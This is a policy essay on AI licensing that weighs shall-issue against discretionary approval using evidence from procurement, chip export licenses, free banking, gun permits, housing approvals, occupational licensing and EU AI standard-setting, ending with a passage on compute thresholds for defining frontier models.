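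Half of the experiment in Pakistan supports a shall-issue license, though the experiment is often cited in favor of discretion. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) studied 600 procurement officers in Punjab province over two years as they bought ordinary goods such as paper and cleaning products. A separate monitoring office had to approve each purchase before the government paid for it, and could delay payment by demanding more documents.

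The researchers gave some officers more autonomy in two ways. The officers could spend about $1,000 in cash without prior approval. For other purchases, they received an official checklist of the documents that the monitors could lawfully require. Prices fell by 9% on average with no loss of quality. The researchers separately tested bonuses for good performance, which lowered prices by 3%, though that drop might have been due to chance.

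The experiment shifted discretion from the monitors to the officers. The monitors correspond to the officials who approve license applications, and the checklist turned their open-ended review into something closer to a shall-issue process. Autonomy reduced prices by up to 20% where monitors delayed many approvals until the end of the financial year, but had no effect where they approved purchases promptly. Because the same officers received both the cash and the checklist, the experiment can't separate their effects.

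### Why the findings differ

The studies partly disagree because they measured different things. Fotak, Szucs and Baltrunaite and their colleagues looked for political ties among the winners. The Gujarat and Punjab experiments measured pollution and prices, and Coviello and colleagues measured how projects turned out. Officials can favor a few friends and still get good results on average, so average results would not reveal the favoritism.

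In Italy, Decarolis and colleagues found extra risk in negotiated contracts only where officials had invited too few bidders. The final version of their study, *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2025), concludes that competition lets governments benefit from discretion while limiting its abuse. An official who must consider several good offers has to pass over a visibly better one to help a friend.

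Favoritism is easier to catch when outsiders can check the result. In Punjab, the researchers recorded exactly what each office bought. VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020) reports that offices paid from 3.5 to 115 rupees for pens worth 25. An auditor can question a purchase like that afterward, and officers who spent cash without prior approval still faced an audit at the end of the year. It is harder to check whether a tariff would have seriously harmed American interests. Discretion can also make checking harder. Baltrunaite and colleagues found that Italian municipalities with more freedom reported less about how their projects turned out.

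The amount of money at stake explains less of the favoritism than one might expect. A tariff exemption raised the median company's market value by about $51 million, judging by share prices, whereas the Pakistani officers were only buying stationery. But Hungarian officials also favored connected companies, on contracts worth less than $90,000 each.

These explanations are uncertain because the studies cover different countries and kinds of decision. Only the Gujarat and Punjab studies were experiments, and neither tested for political favoritism. Coviello and colleagues warn that in countries with looser regulation than Italy, their results may not hold and discretion could do more harm than good.

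### Licenses to sell AI chips to China

The closest case from the AI industry is the American license to export advanced chips to China, which the Commerce Department grants under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), policymakers wrote the act broadly to give agencies room for interpretation, and courts tend to uphold agencies' export decisions.

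In April 2025 the U.S. government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. In August, after talks between President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the government agreed to grant licenses in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. AMD, a smaller American chipmaker, accepted the same terms for its own chip. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation setting out the payment.

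In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. The Commerce Department issued rules in January 2026 for chips up to roughly that level. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such applications, and now it would consider them case by case if they met published conditions, including these:

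- The chip stays below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth.
- The seller has enough supply for American customers.
- Shipments to China are no more than half of the product's shipments to the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips before export.
- The buyer has procedures to prevent unauthorized use.

The government collected its 25% through a new tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so the tariff would apply to those that came to the United States for testing on their way to China.

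Nvidia and AMD got the same rate in the 2025 deal, so it is not clear evidence of favoritism between companies. But it does show that officials with unlimited grounds for refusal can ask for things unrelated to the risk. If H20 chips endanger national security, a share of the revenue doesn't make them safer. There were also no published terms for a chipmaker to accept if its chief executive couldn't get a meeting with the president.

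The January rules improved on this by listing what every seller had to prove. But they still left the final decision to officials, as may-issue gun permit laws do, and didn't specify how officials would choose between two Chinese buyers with equally good procedures.

### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

Tariff exemptions are a better guide to frontier AI licensing than the procurement of pens or roadworks. Political appointees controlled the exemptions, the criteria depended on broad judgments about the national interest, and each decision could be worth tens of millions of dollars. The American decisions about AI models in 2026 had the same features, with much more money at stake. The officials in Punjab and Gujarat, by contrast, were doing routine work, and few politicians would have cared about purchases of pens.

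Only one company can win a contract, so helping a friend means rejecting everyone else. A licensing official can approve both Tern and its rival, so there is less need to harm one to help the other. Favoritism is therefore more likely to affect the timing and conditions of a license than who gets one. If officials approved the rival's model three months before Tern's, the rival could win most of the customers, and officials could explain Tern's delay as extra care.

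Safety is also much harder to check afterward than the price of a pen or the cost of a road. If officials refuse a safe model, nobody learns how it would have performed, and years may pass without an accident after they approve a dangerous one as a favor to a friend. AI licensing therefore mostly lacks the conditions that seem to have kept officials with discretion honest in Punjab.

Publicity offers some protection, since journalists follow every major decision about a frontier model. But the tariff study suggests that favoritism can persist even when the public can see it. Investors seem to have partly anticipated it, since a company's shares rose by about 2% when it got an exemption that its donations had made unlikely, but the news had no clear effect on the price if its donations had made approval likely.

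The small number of AI developers would make favoritism very hard to detect statistically. Suppose politically friendly applicants have an 18.5% chance of approval and others 14.6%, a gap about as large as the effect of Republican donations in the tariff study. Researchers would need about 1,400 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If ten developers each submitted four models a year, collecting those 2,800 applications would take 70 years. Anyone looking for favoritism would therefore have to compare individual decisions, so officials would need to record the evidence and reasons for each one.

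## What happened where officials lost the power to refuse?

Bank charters, gun permits and housing approvals have all moved from discretionary to shall-issue approval in parts of the United States. More than half the states made this change for bank charters between 1837 and 1860. In 2022 the Supreme Court made the last seven may-issue jurisdictions change their gun permit rules, and since 2017 California has barred cities from refusing some apartment buildings. Banking has the longest record of the three, and economists can measure in dollars the harm the banks did.

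### Bank charters for sale

In the early nineteenth century, American banks issued banknotes, paper money that they promised to exchange for gold or silver coin on demand. Opening a bank in New York required a special act of the legislature. Bodenhorn (2004), in *Free Banking and Bank Entry in Nineteenth-Century New York*, traces charges of bribery back to 1803, when legislators were to receive shares in a proposed bank in Albany. In 1812, lobbyists for another bank handed out so much cash that the governor suspended the legislature for sixty days. The bank got its charter soon after the legislators returned.

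By the 1830s Martin Van Buren's party machine was giving charters and shares to its supporters. In 1836 it divided the shares of 12 new banks so unfairly that even the state's partisan bank commissioners objected. Voters removed the party from power the next year, during an economic slump, and in 1838 the new legislature passed the Free Banking Act.

Under the act, anyone with the minimum capital could open a bank. To issue notes, the bank had to deposit approved government bonds or mortgages with the state comptroller, who gave it printed notes in return. If the bank refused to exchange a note for coin and didn't resume payment within 10 days, the comptroller sold the collateral and repaid the noteholders. Michigan had passed a similar law in 1837, and 18 states had one by 1860.

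New banks opened much faster. Bodenhorn compared New York counties with Massachusetts counties of similar population and growth. A New York county could expect only about a fifth as many new banks as a similar Massachusetts county from 1830 to 1837, but 23% to 50% more from 1850 to 1857.

Investment in banking didn't rise to match. In the 1850s, bank capital per person still grew by about $6 less in a New York county than in a similar Massachusetts one. Bodenhorn's explanation is that the bond requirement made owning a bank less profitable by tying up money the bank could otherwise have lent.

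Massachusetts's experience suggests that shall-issue laws don't explain all of the growth in banking. Its legislature kept its discretion but approved banks freely, partly because the state taxed their capital. By 1860, Massachusetts had $54 of bank capital per person, compared with about $29 in New York. Massachusetts passed its own free banking law in 1851, but most founders continued to ask the legislature for charters.

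*Bank Deregulation, Competition and Economic Growth* (Ager and Spargoli, 2013) studied counties across the country and estimated that free banking laws raised the share of new banks by 35% relative to its average, and the share of failed banks by 137%. Output per person rose by 20%. States may have passed these laws when they expected to grow anyway, but the results held in a comparison of neighboring counties on either side of a state border.

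### What noteholders lost

Rolnick and Weber (1983), in *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era*, examined state auditors' reports for four states and found that free banking was less disastrous than historians had long claimed. Earlier accounts described "wildcat" banks that opened in remote places, flooded the towns with notes and vanished. Almost half of the 709 free banks in the reports closed before 1863, but most of those repaid their noteholders in full. The table counts a bank as failed only if it closed and paid less than face value.

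| State | Free banks | Share that failed | Lowest average value of a $1 note | Estimated total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 449 | 8% | $0.99 | $597,000 |
| Wisconsin | 140 | 26% | $0.88 | $503,000 |
| Indiana | 104 | 31% | $0.92 | $374,000 |
| Minnesota | 16 | 56% | $0.46 | $165,000 |

The data on New York's note values start in 1843, so they leave out the state's worst period. Dwyer (1996), in *Wildcat Banking, Banking Panics, and Free Banking in the United States*, reports that people holding notes from the state's free banks lost 4% in 1842 but less than 0.1% a year in the 1850s.

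The four-state figures also leave out Illinois, which had more free banks than any state except New York (Economopoulos, *Illinois Free Banking Experience*, 1988). Jaremski's *Free Bank Failures* (2010) counted 872 free banks nationally and found that almost 30% failed, about twice the rate in the four states. Jaremski concluded that the underlying problem was backing notes with bonds, though individual banks could have survived by making more varied loans and issuing fewer notes.

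### How states valued the collateral

The states' free banking laws looked similar, but New York notes were nearly always safe, while Minnesota notes could lose more than half their value. Much of the difference came from how each state valued the collateral behind the notes.

Suppose a bond has a face value of $100 but sells for $80. If the state accepts it at face value, a founder can buy it for $80 and receive $100 in notes. He can spend the notes on perhaps $90 worth of goods and leave town with a $10 profit. The state then sells the bond for $80, and the noteholders lose a fifth of their money. If the state accepts the bond at its market price, the founder receives only $80 in notes and has nothing to gain by disappearing.

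New York made this mistake in its first law and corrected it in 1840 by valuing bonds at face value or market price, whichever was lower. Michigan's first law was worse because it accepted mortgages and personal guarantees. *The Free Banking Era* (Rockoff, 1974) describes how a founder could mortgage worthless land, have friends certify its value and exchange the mortgage for notes. Michigan also let banks stop paying out coin for a time. The state had nine banks in January 1837, forty by February 1838 and nine again by September 1839.

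Some founders cheated. Michigan required banks to hold coin, and at one bank inspectors found lead and nails under the top layer of silver in its boxes. Dwyer roughly estimates that noteholders lost between 30% and 60% of face value, although Rolnick and Weber cite a commissioners' report that suggests smaller losses. Michigan's second law, in 1857, had much stricter rules on collateral, and Rockoff found no sign of wildcat banking under it.

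Minnesota's written criteria were better than the way officials applied them. The Minnesota Legislature's *An Act to authorize and regulate the business of Banking* (1858) required the state auditor to mark down any bond that had lost 10% or more of its value, and barred bonds that he and the governor considered insecure. Then the state's own railroad bonds collapsed in value, amid threats that Minnesota wouldn't repay them. According to Rockoff, the official in charge was reluctant to mark them down because that might look as if the state was disowning its debt. He went on accepting nearly worthless bonds at 95% of face value.

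Economists disagree about how much of the trouble elsewhere came from bad valuation. Rockoff suspected that Indiana's auditor had also accepted bonds at face value, but Dwyer reports that later research found this practice only in New York's first two years. In *A New Explanation for Free Bank Failures*, Rolnick and Weber (1982) argued that falling bond prices, rather than fraud, caused most of the bank failures. In both explanations the weakness was in the collateral, because the state either misjudged what bonds were worth or allowed bonds that could lose their value too quickly.

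New York's correction may have worsened the second problem after other states copied it. A bank received no notes for the part of a bond's price above face value, so it had a reason to avoid the safest and most expensive bonds. Dwyer suggests this is why banks in Illinois and Wisconsin held so many bonds from southern states. The prices of those bonds crashed in April 1861, when the Civil War began. Of the roughly 100 free banks in Illinois, 80 failed between October 1860 and April 1862.

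Congress kept open entry in the national banking system it created in 1863, but allowed only US Treasury bonds as collateral. Carlson (2026), in *A brief history of bank notes in the United States*, found that the new notes all traded at full value once the Treasury began redeeming them around the country in 1874. The public trusted the notes even during banking panics. The bonds secured only the notes, so depositors had no such protection.

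In a shall-issue AI license, test results would do the work of the collateral, and a regulator could overvalue them in the same way.

### Gun permits after *Bruen*

New York used to require applicants for a concealed-handgun permit to show "proper cause", which meant a special need, such as threats from a former spouse, rather than a general wish for self-defense. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down this test by six votes to three. *Is Bruen Constitutional?* (Samaha, 2023) notes that the Court preserved shall-issue permits, which 43 states already used, and argues that rejecting one system while keeping the other is hard to reconcile with the historical method the Court claimed to follow.

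In footnote 9 of the ruling, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, the Court said shall-issue laws appeared to contain "narrow, objective, and definite standards", such as a background check or safety course, whereas proper cause required officials to weigh facts and form an opinion. The Court also said a shall-issue law could be challenged if long waits or "exorbitant" fees kept ordinary people from getting permits. It didn't specify whether a wait became too long after weeks, months or years, a question raised on The Volokh Conspiracy.

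A federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, has since read the footnote in the states' favor. In *Maryland Shall Issue, Inc. v. Wes Moore* (2024), gun owners argued that Maryland's license to buy a handgun violated their rights by making them wait. The court replied that shall-issue licensing is presumptively constitutional even though it causes some delay.

The states that lost their discretion responded in different ways. Within two weeks of the ruling, Maryland's governor told the police to stop asking applicants for a "good and substantial reason", and applications rose to several times their earlier level. About a week after the ruling, New York passed a law that dropped the "proper cause" test but required 18 hours of training, character references, an interview and a list of the applicant's social media accounts.

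New York also kept a requirement of "good moral character", which it defined as the temperament and judgment to be trusted with a weapon. This is a standard, so a licensing officer must still form an opinion about each applicant. A federal appeals court blocked the social media requirement but let the character test stand. A year after *Bruen*, *It's a Feature, not a Bug* (2023), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, said that the number of permits in New York City had fallen. A fall in one year could reflect a backlog as well as obstruction.

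Hawaii barred permit holders from carrying handguns into shops and other private property open to the public unless the owner had expressly agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down that law in *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026).

### Did more permits mean more violence?

Most of the evidence on violence comes from states that switched to shall-issue permits decades before *Bruen*. In 1997 the economists John Lott and David Mustard reported that violent crime had fallen in those states, and suggested that armed citizens deterred criminals. In 2004 a National Research Council panel reviewed this work and concluded that the data couldn't show an effect in either direction, because small changes in the statistical model changed the answer. One difficulty was that the crack epidemic hit states at different times, and some of the worst-hit states had kept discretionary permits.

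In 2019, John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber used another method, comparing each state that switched with a weighted mix of other states with similar crime rates before the change. After ten years, violent crime was 13% to 15% higher than this comparison predicted. Carlisle Moody and Thomas Marvell, who had earlier found benefits from such laws, disputed the method and the result. Recent research tends to show an increase in violence, but its size is uncertain.

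Later work on large cities by Donohue and other colleagues suggests how crime could rise even if permit holders rarely commit it. More people carried guns, thieves stole more of them, and police solved fewer violent crimes. If this is right, checking individual applicants could not have prevented the harm, because it came from the total number of guns in public.

### Apartment buildings in Los Angeles

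Cities often approve apartment buildings through a discretionary process, in which a public body must vote for a proposal before the developer can apply for a building permit. With by-right approval, a developer whose plans follow the published zoning rules can apply for the permit without a vote. The two are usually hard to compare because cities tend to reserve by-right approval for small, simple projects.

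A Los Angeles program that began in 2017 made the comparison fairer by opening the by-right route to many large buildings near public transit. *Does Discretion Delay Development?* (Manville, Monkkonen and colleagues, 2023) examined about 350 apartment projects that received permits between January 2018 and March 2020. After adjusting for differences between projects and neighborhoods, the researchers found that by-right projects got permits 28% faster than discretionary ones. Their approval times also varied less, which helps a developer who pays interest on a loan while waiting.

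A policy brief by the same team, *By Transit, By-Right*, gives the median times without those adjustments:

| | By-right | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the transit program** | 434 days | 487 days |
| **Outside the program** | 492 days | 731 days |

Discretionary projects took 239 days longer than by-right projects outside the program but only 53 days longer inside it, where the city had also simplified the process for many discretionary projects. Better-organized discretionary review was therefore about as fast as ordinary by-right approval. Even the fastest route took well over a year, because by-right projects still needed a building permit.

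Developers partly chose their own route, so the 28% may overstate the effect. A developer with an unusual design might need a vote for a zoning exception, and such a project could have been slow under any system. The researchers acknowledge some such bias. They still recommend more by-right approval, and note that average project size and the number of homes for low-income households rose as approvals got faster.

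Faster approval could lead to much more building. In *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply*, Gabriel and Kung (2024) studied every apartment project that Los Angeles permitted from 2010 to 2022. They estimate that cutting approval times and their uncertainty by 25% would raise housing production by 11.9% just because projects would finish sooner. If developers also started more projects in response, the increase would be 33%.

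California went further in 2017 with Senate Bill 35, which requires officials in cities that are behind on their housing targets to approve qualifying apartment buildings without a vote. Officials may apply only objective standards, which the law defines as involving "no personal or subjective judgment by a public official". The Terner Center at the University of California, Berkeley, counted more than 18,000 homes proposed under the law by the end of 2021, mostly in projects for lower-income tenants. The count doesn't measure how many of those homes developers would have built without the law.

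None of this shows whether removing officials' discretion affects safety, because by-right buildings must still meet the fire and earthquake codes, and inspectors still check them. Officials lost the power to decide whether a building belonged in the neighborhood, and any harm from that would fall mainly on neighbors who dislike the result.

### How judgment returned

Shall-issue approval widened or sped up entry in all three fields, but officials often kept or regained some discretion. Minnesota's auditor used it to value the railroad bonds, and New York's licensing officers use it to assess character. In banking, officials eventually regained the power to refuse. The national system had been open in the 1860s, but by the 1970s the Comptroller of the Currency was judging applications on management and community need, as Diver described. California's definition of an objective standard is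 the most direct attempt to keep judgment out, and an AI law could borrow it.

Bad criteria were also easier to spot in banking than they would be in AI, where a regulator has no market price to check for signs that its tests have become too easy. Bonds traded in New York every day, so anyone could compare a bond's price with the value the state gave it. Publishers sold lists of what each bank's notes were worth. Carlson writes that Michigan's notes lost much more of their value than New York's in times of financial stress.

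The dangers in these fields also stayed much the same for years. Apartment buildings, for example, did not change every few months in ways that made the fire code useless. The collapse of southern bonds in 1861 came closest to a sudden change. The free banking laws already required banks to add collateral or withdraw notes when bond prices fell, but most of the Illinois banks failed anyway.

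## Can incumbents shape the published criteria?

A duty to license every qualified applicant keeps a market open only if newcomers can afford to qualify. The bonds New York required from free banks made banking less attractive but also protected banknote holders. Incumbents, however, can press for conditions that mostly keep others out. When officials must approve everyone who meets the criteria, lobbying is most effective while those criteria are being drafted.

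Suppose Tern's well-connected rival can no longer ask an official to refuse Tern. It still has several ways to use the criteria:

- It could ask for expensive tests, because it can spread the cost over many more customers than Tern has.
- It could ask the drafters to require a particular method, such as its own system for monitoring models. Tern would have to rebuild its software even if its own method worked equally well.
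- It could suggest a compute threshold that Tern's model exceeds and its own model doesn't.
- It could ask for grandfathering, which exempts companies already in the market from new criteria. The FAA did this for five years for companies that already held launch licenses.

Each of these requests could also have an honest purpose. Dangerous models may need expensive tests, and a sudden change of criteria can hurt customers who rely on an existing product. So it is hard to tell from a criterion's text why somebody wanted it.

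### What a fixed cost does to a small developer

Suppose meeting the criteria costs every applicant $10 million. That is 1% of a $1 billion project and 20% of a $50 million one. If each project would otherwise earn a profit of 15% on its cost, the large one still makes $140 million. The small one goes from a profit of $7.5 million to a loss of $2.5 million, and no project under about $67 million would break even. If the small developer had to repeat the whole process for four updates a year, it would pay another $40 million a year.

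An exemption for small projects would solve this only if small projects were less dangerous. A $50 million model might be as useful for attacking a computer network as a more expensive one, in which case it would need the same tests. The government could instead pay for the tests, which would cost $100 million a year for ten small applicants.

### The accountants' extra year

The best evidence on how criteria restrict entry comes from occupational licenses, which about a quarter of American employees need. Most requirements, such as exams and years of study, are fixed in advance, so officials have relatively little discretion over individual applicants.

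Only certified public accountants (CPAs) may audit American public companies. They used to need 120 semester hours of college, or about four years. In 1988, 84% of the voting members of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's national association, backed a requirement of 150 hours for new members. State boards then added the requirement to their licensing rules, and by 2016 it applied in all 54 US licensing jurisdictions. People who already had a license were exempt.

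Supporters expected the extra year to attract better candidates and improve audits. But most states didn't increase the number of accounting and business courses they required, so candidates could fill the year with other subjects. Universities, as well as accountants, had an interest in how the requirement was worded. In Oklahoma, a bill that would have required graduate courses failed after four-year universities lobbied against it. It passed once the wording let their own courses count.

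States adopted the rule at different times, so *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios 2022) compares universities in states that had it with universities in states that didn't yet. The rule reduced the number of first-time CPA exam candidates by about 15%. The number who passed all four sections at one sitting fell by 10%, and the number who failed all four fell by 14%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The rule therefore discouraged strong candidates as well as weak ones. In the year before it took effect, the number of candidates rose by 21%, apparently because people hurried to qualify under the old requirement. That rush doesn't explain the whole fall, because numbers were still down three years after the change.

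To test whether the new rule improved quality, Barrios collected the online résumés of about 17,600 CPAs in 11 states. Those who had qualified under the rule didn't win promotion faster or stay longer at their firms or in public accounting. They also didn't write more sophisticated job descriptions, which was a rough test of the promise that they would communicate better.

These measures are indirect, since a career can go well for reasons that have little to do with good audits. The résumés are also self-reported. The study aimed for a sample large enough to detect differences of 10% to 25%, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants* reports that related research found no fall in misconduct among CPAs.

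Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter (2024), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, found that the decline in entry from the extra year was 13% greater for minority candidates than for others.

The evidence that the rule restricted entry is much stronger than the evidence that accountants wanted to keep competitors out. Congress was investigating why some companies had failed soon after auditors approved their accounts, and the profession wanted to avoid federal regulation. Barrios also had no data on whether existing accountants earned more afterward.

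### Dentists and teeth whitening

The motive was easier to see in North Carolina, where dentists regulated their own market. Six of the eight members of the state's dental board had to be practicing dentists elected by other dentists. When people without dental licenses began to offer teeth whitening, dentists complained to the board about their low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering whitening businesses and manufacturers to stop, often warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. State law didn't say that whitening was dentistry, but the businesses stopped anyway.

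The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, brought an administrative complaint against North Carolina's Board of Dental Examiners and ruled that the board had broken that law. States can normally restrict competition without breaking antitrust law. In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates has this protection only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of the board's decisions, be able to veto them and do no business in the market. The Court was worried that people in the board members' position would confuse their own interests with the public's, though it didn't accuse the members of bad faith.

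The dental board claimed that a new service required an existing license, so it didn't need to change the criteria for getting one. An AI licensing board with many members from large developers could similarly decide that a competitor's product counts as a frontier model and therefore needs a license. The same conflict of interest could arise if independent verification organizations, private bodies that would audit developers under a government license, wrote tests for the companies that paid them.

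### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The European Union has handed much of the drafting of its AI criteria to private bodies. Its AI Act sets general duties for high-risk systems, such as some of those used in schools, workplaces and courts. For example, a provider must reduce the risks to an "acceptable" level. Technical standards will fill in the details. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows a standard that the European Commission has approved. These standards will therefore work much like the criteria for a shall-issue license, although most companies will assess themselves.

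A joint committee of two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. The committee doesn't publish a list of members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked for people who said online that they took part. For *Bias baked in* (2025), it found 143, of whom it counted 54 from companies and 24 from consultancies, or 55% together. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each.

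A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One participant described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. Companies can also influence the first draft. Kris Shrishak, who took part for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that drafting often starts from an empty page, so those who already have an internal policy on the subject can shape how the standard approaches it. A company has to change little to follow a standard that is close to its own policy.

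The European Commission told the campaigners in January 2025 that industry had the majority, and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. A year later, it told the EU's ombudsman that it had no official figures, but that a 2025 committee survey found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The difference may come from how each count treated consultants. Without consultants, companies make up only 38% of the campaigners' list. Nobody outside the committee can check, because even its internal membership list leaves out employers.

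The Commission has some control over the result because its officials attend meetings, though without a vote, and it can reject a finished standard. It has already ruled that an international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, doesn't meet the Act's requirements for quality management, partly because "risk" means something different in each. The ruling mattered because global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones, according to the committee's chair at the time. An organization for small businesses also leads the working group on risk and quality management. On November 25, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration but suggested ways to make the process more open.

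The campaigners mainly accuse large companies of wanting standards that are light and hard to enforce. The accountants' rule instead made entry harder. Light standards would harm the public, but they would help Tern as well as its rival unless they also required procedures that only big companies have.

A similar dispute arose over Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act's rules for them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which concluded that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from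 early on in the process". Better access doesn't show how much of the text the companies changed. The largest companies didn't all get what they wanted, since Meta refused to sign the code and said it went far beyond the Act.

### Why drafters need the developers

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objected to licensing two months after Sam Altman asked Congress for it. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that newcomers would need permission to build anything as good as the leading models, which would make established companies even harder to challenge. He also argued that the licensing board would become extremely valuable to capture, because it would decide who could build the world's most powerful technology. He wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI instead of model development.

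A shall-issue license resolves only part of this objection. It removes the board's final say over individual applicants, but newcomers still have to pay for the tests, and someone still has to write them. Regulating uses doesn't avoid the drafting problem either. Howard cited the EU's high-risk rules as a better approach, but the CEN and CENELEC committee is now turning those same rules into standards.

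Drafters also need developers' knowledge. The Commission argues that turning legal duties into technical specifications takes industry expertise. The need is even greater for frontier models, because few people outside the leading companies have studied them closely. Without developers' help, drafters could require tests that nobody can run, or miss an easy way to pass. In his Brookings article, Tom Wheeler accepted that industry groups can update technical standards quickly. But he warned against letting the people who write the software also make the rules, and wanted a federal agency to approve the standards.

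Regulators who need developers' knowledge can get it without giving developers a vote on the criteria. A company's engineers can report how often a test wrongly fails a safe model, and people with no stake in the market can then decide how many such errors to accept.

### Bent criteria and bent decisions

Influence over published criteria is easier to detect than influence over individual decisions. Competitors, journalists and judges can examine a published criterion, and one successful challenge removes it for every applicant. An official who decides case by case can quietly favor a friend year after year, giving a different reason each time.

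A biased criterion affects every newcomer for as long as it lasts. Suppose ten small companies apply each year. An official who unfairly rejects two of them each year harms 20 over a decade. A criterion that none of the ten can meet harms 20 in two years and 100 in a decade. In this example, influence over criteria does less harm than influence over officials only if someone fixes the bad criterion within two years.

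The accountants' rule lasted much longer. The profession voted for it in 1988, and states have only recently begun to offer ways around it. At least half are now creating routes that require less education and often accept work experience instead. One reason for the delay may be that the people a criterion harms most never enter the market. A company that officials refuse to license has a grievance and may have a lawyer, but a student who chose another career because of the extra year had little reason to sue.

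It might also be harder to prove that a criterion for AI licenses is bad. Barrios could compare states and universities because the states changed their rules at different times. A single national license for a dozen developers would allow no such comparison.

### Making criteria harder to bend

Open drafting is the easiest protection against incumbents' influence. European standards already go through a public enquiry, where anyone in a member country with an interest in a draft can comment on it, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). By then, however, the committee has settled the structure and much of the wording. Corporate Europe Observatory wants the minutes, working documents and experts' employers to be public, and wants consultants to name their clients. The Commission replied that disclosing the preparatory documents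 would harm the standards organizations' commercial interests, since they sell the finished standards. A government that wrote its own licensing criteria and published them for free wouldn't have that problem.

Commenting takes time and expertise that small companies and charities lack. The EU gives about €4.2 million a year to four organizations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in all standards work. This funding helps, but a large developer could easily spend more on AI standards alone.

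The drafters could also publish what each requirement would cost a $50 million project and a $1 billion project. The draft would then show that the $10 million requirement in the example would cost the smaller project 20% of its budget and the larger one 1%, and supporters would have to explain how much it improves safety. Companies may exaggerate their costs, so the regulator should compare the estimates with what the first applicants spend.

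Performance criteria, which specify a result instead of a method, would stop a company from turning its own procedures into law. Wheeler's example is a talking Elmo doll, which had to meet the Federal Communications Commission's limits on radio signals but could otherwise have any design. The European Commission's checklist for standards likewise calls for reproducible tests and requirements about the product, not its maker's resources. For AI, performance criteria work only where someone can measure the result. Nobody can measure whether a developer's security would stop a foreign intelligence service, so some criteria will have to describe methods. The law could accept equally safe alternatives, as the FAA's launch rules do, but Tern might spend more proving that its own method qualified than it would adopting its rival's.

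Expiry dates limit how long a bad criterion can stay in force. If each criterion lapsed after two years unless the regulator renewed it, its supporters would have to defend it again with evidence from actual applications. But renewal also gives incumbents another chance to lobby, and companies that have already paid to comply have a reason to keep the requirement for those that haven't. The regulator should therefore have to show what problems a criterion has helped detect before renewing it, and let it lapse if its only known effect is fewer applicants.

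## Do fixed criteria miss new AI risks, and does discretion catch them?

A criterion can be free of incumbents' influence and still miss a danger. It may measure a proxy that no longer correlates with the danger, it may become outdated as models improve, or its writers may never have thought of the danger. All three problems were visible in the second half of 2026.

### Compute as a proxy

Most legal definitions of a frontier model are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, an AI transparency law from later that year, also uses 10²⁶. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as having "high impact capabilities" if its training took more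 than 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. A licensing law could use such a threshold to decide who must apply.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that compute is an appealing criterion because a developer can estimate it before training starts and officials can verify it. But compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for risk.

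Better training methods have already weakened the link between compute and ability. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A LessWrong forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that the figure covers every stage of training, but one reply points out that Fable and Mythos could still have used more. A licensing threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore have exempted most of Anthropic's new models, though perhaps not the strongest.

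The same reply shows how quickly a compute threshold can become outdated. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer could now train an equally capable model with 10²⁶. Both figures are guesses, but any gain in efficiency lowers the number of operations needed.

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, creates another gap. Suppose the stronger model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the distilled model took 10²⁵. The distilled model may acquire much of the dangerous skill while staying far below the threshold, unless the law also counts the stronger model's training. In November 2026 Reuters quoted a US official as saying Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

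Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it use more computing power on each problem, for example to try many solutions and check them. The training total doesn't include this extra computing power.

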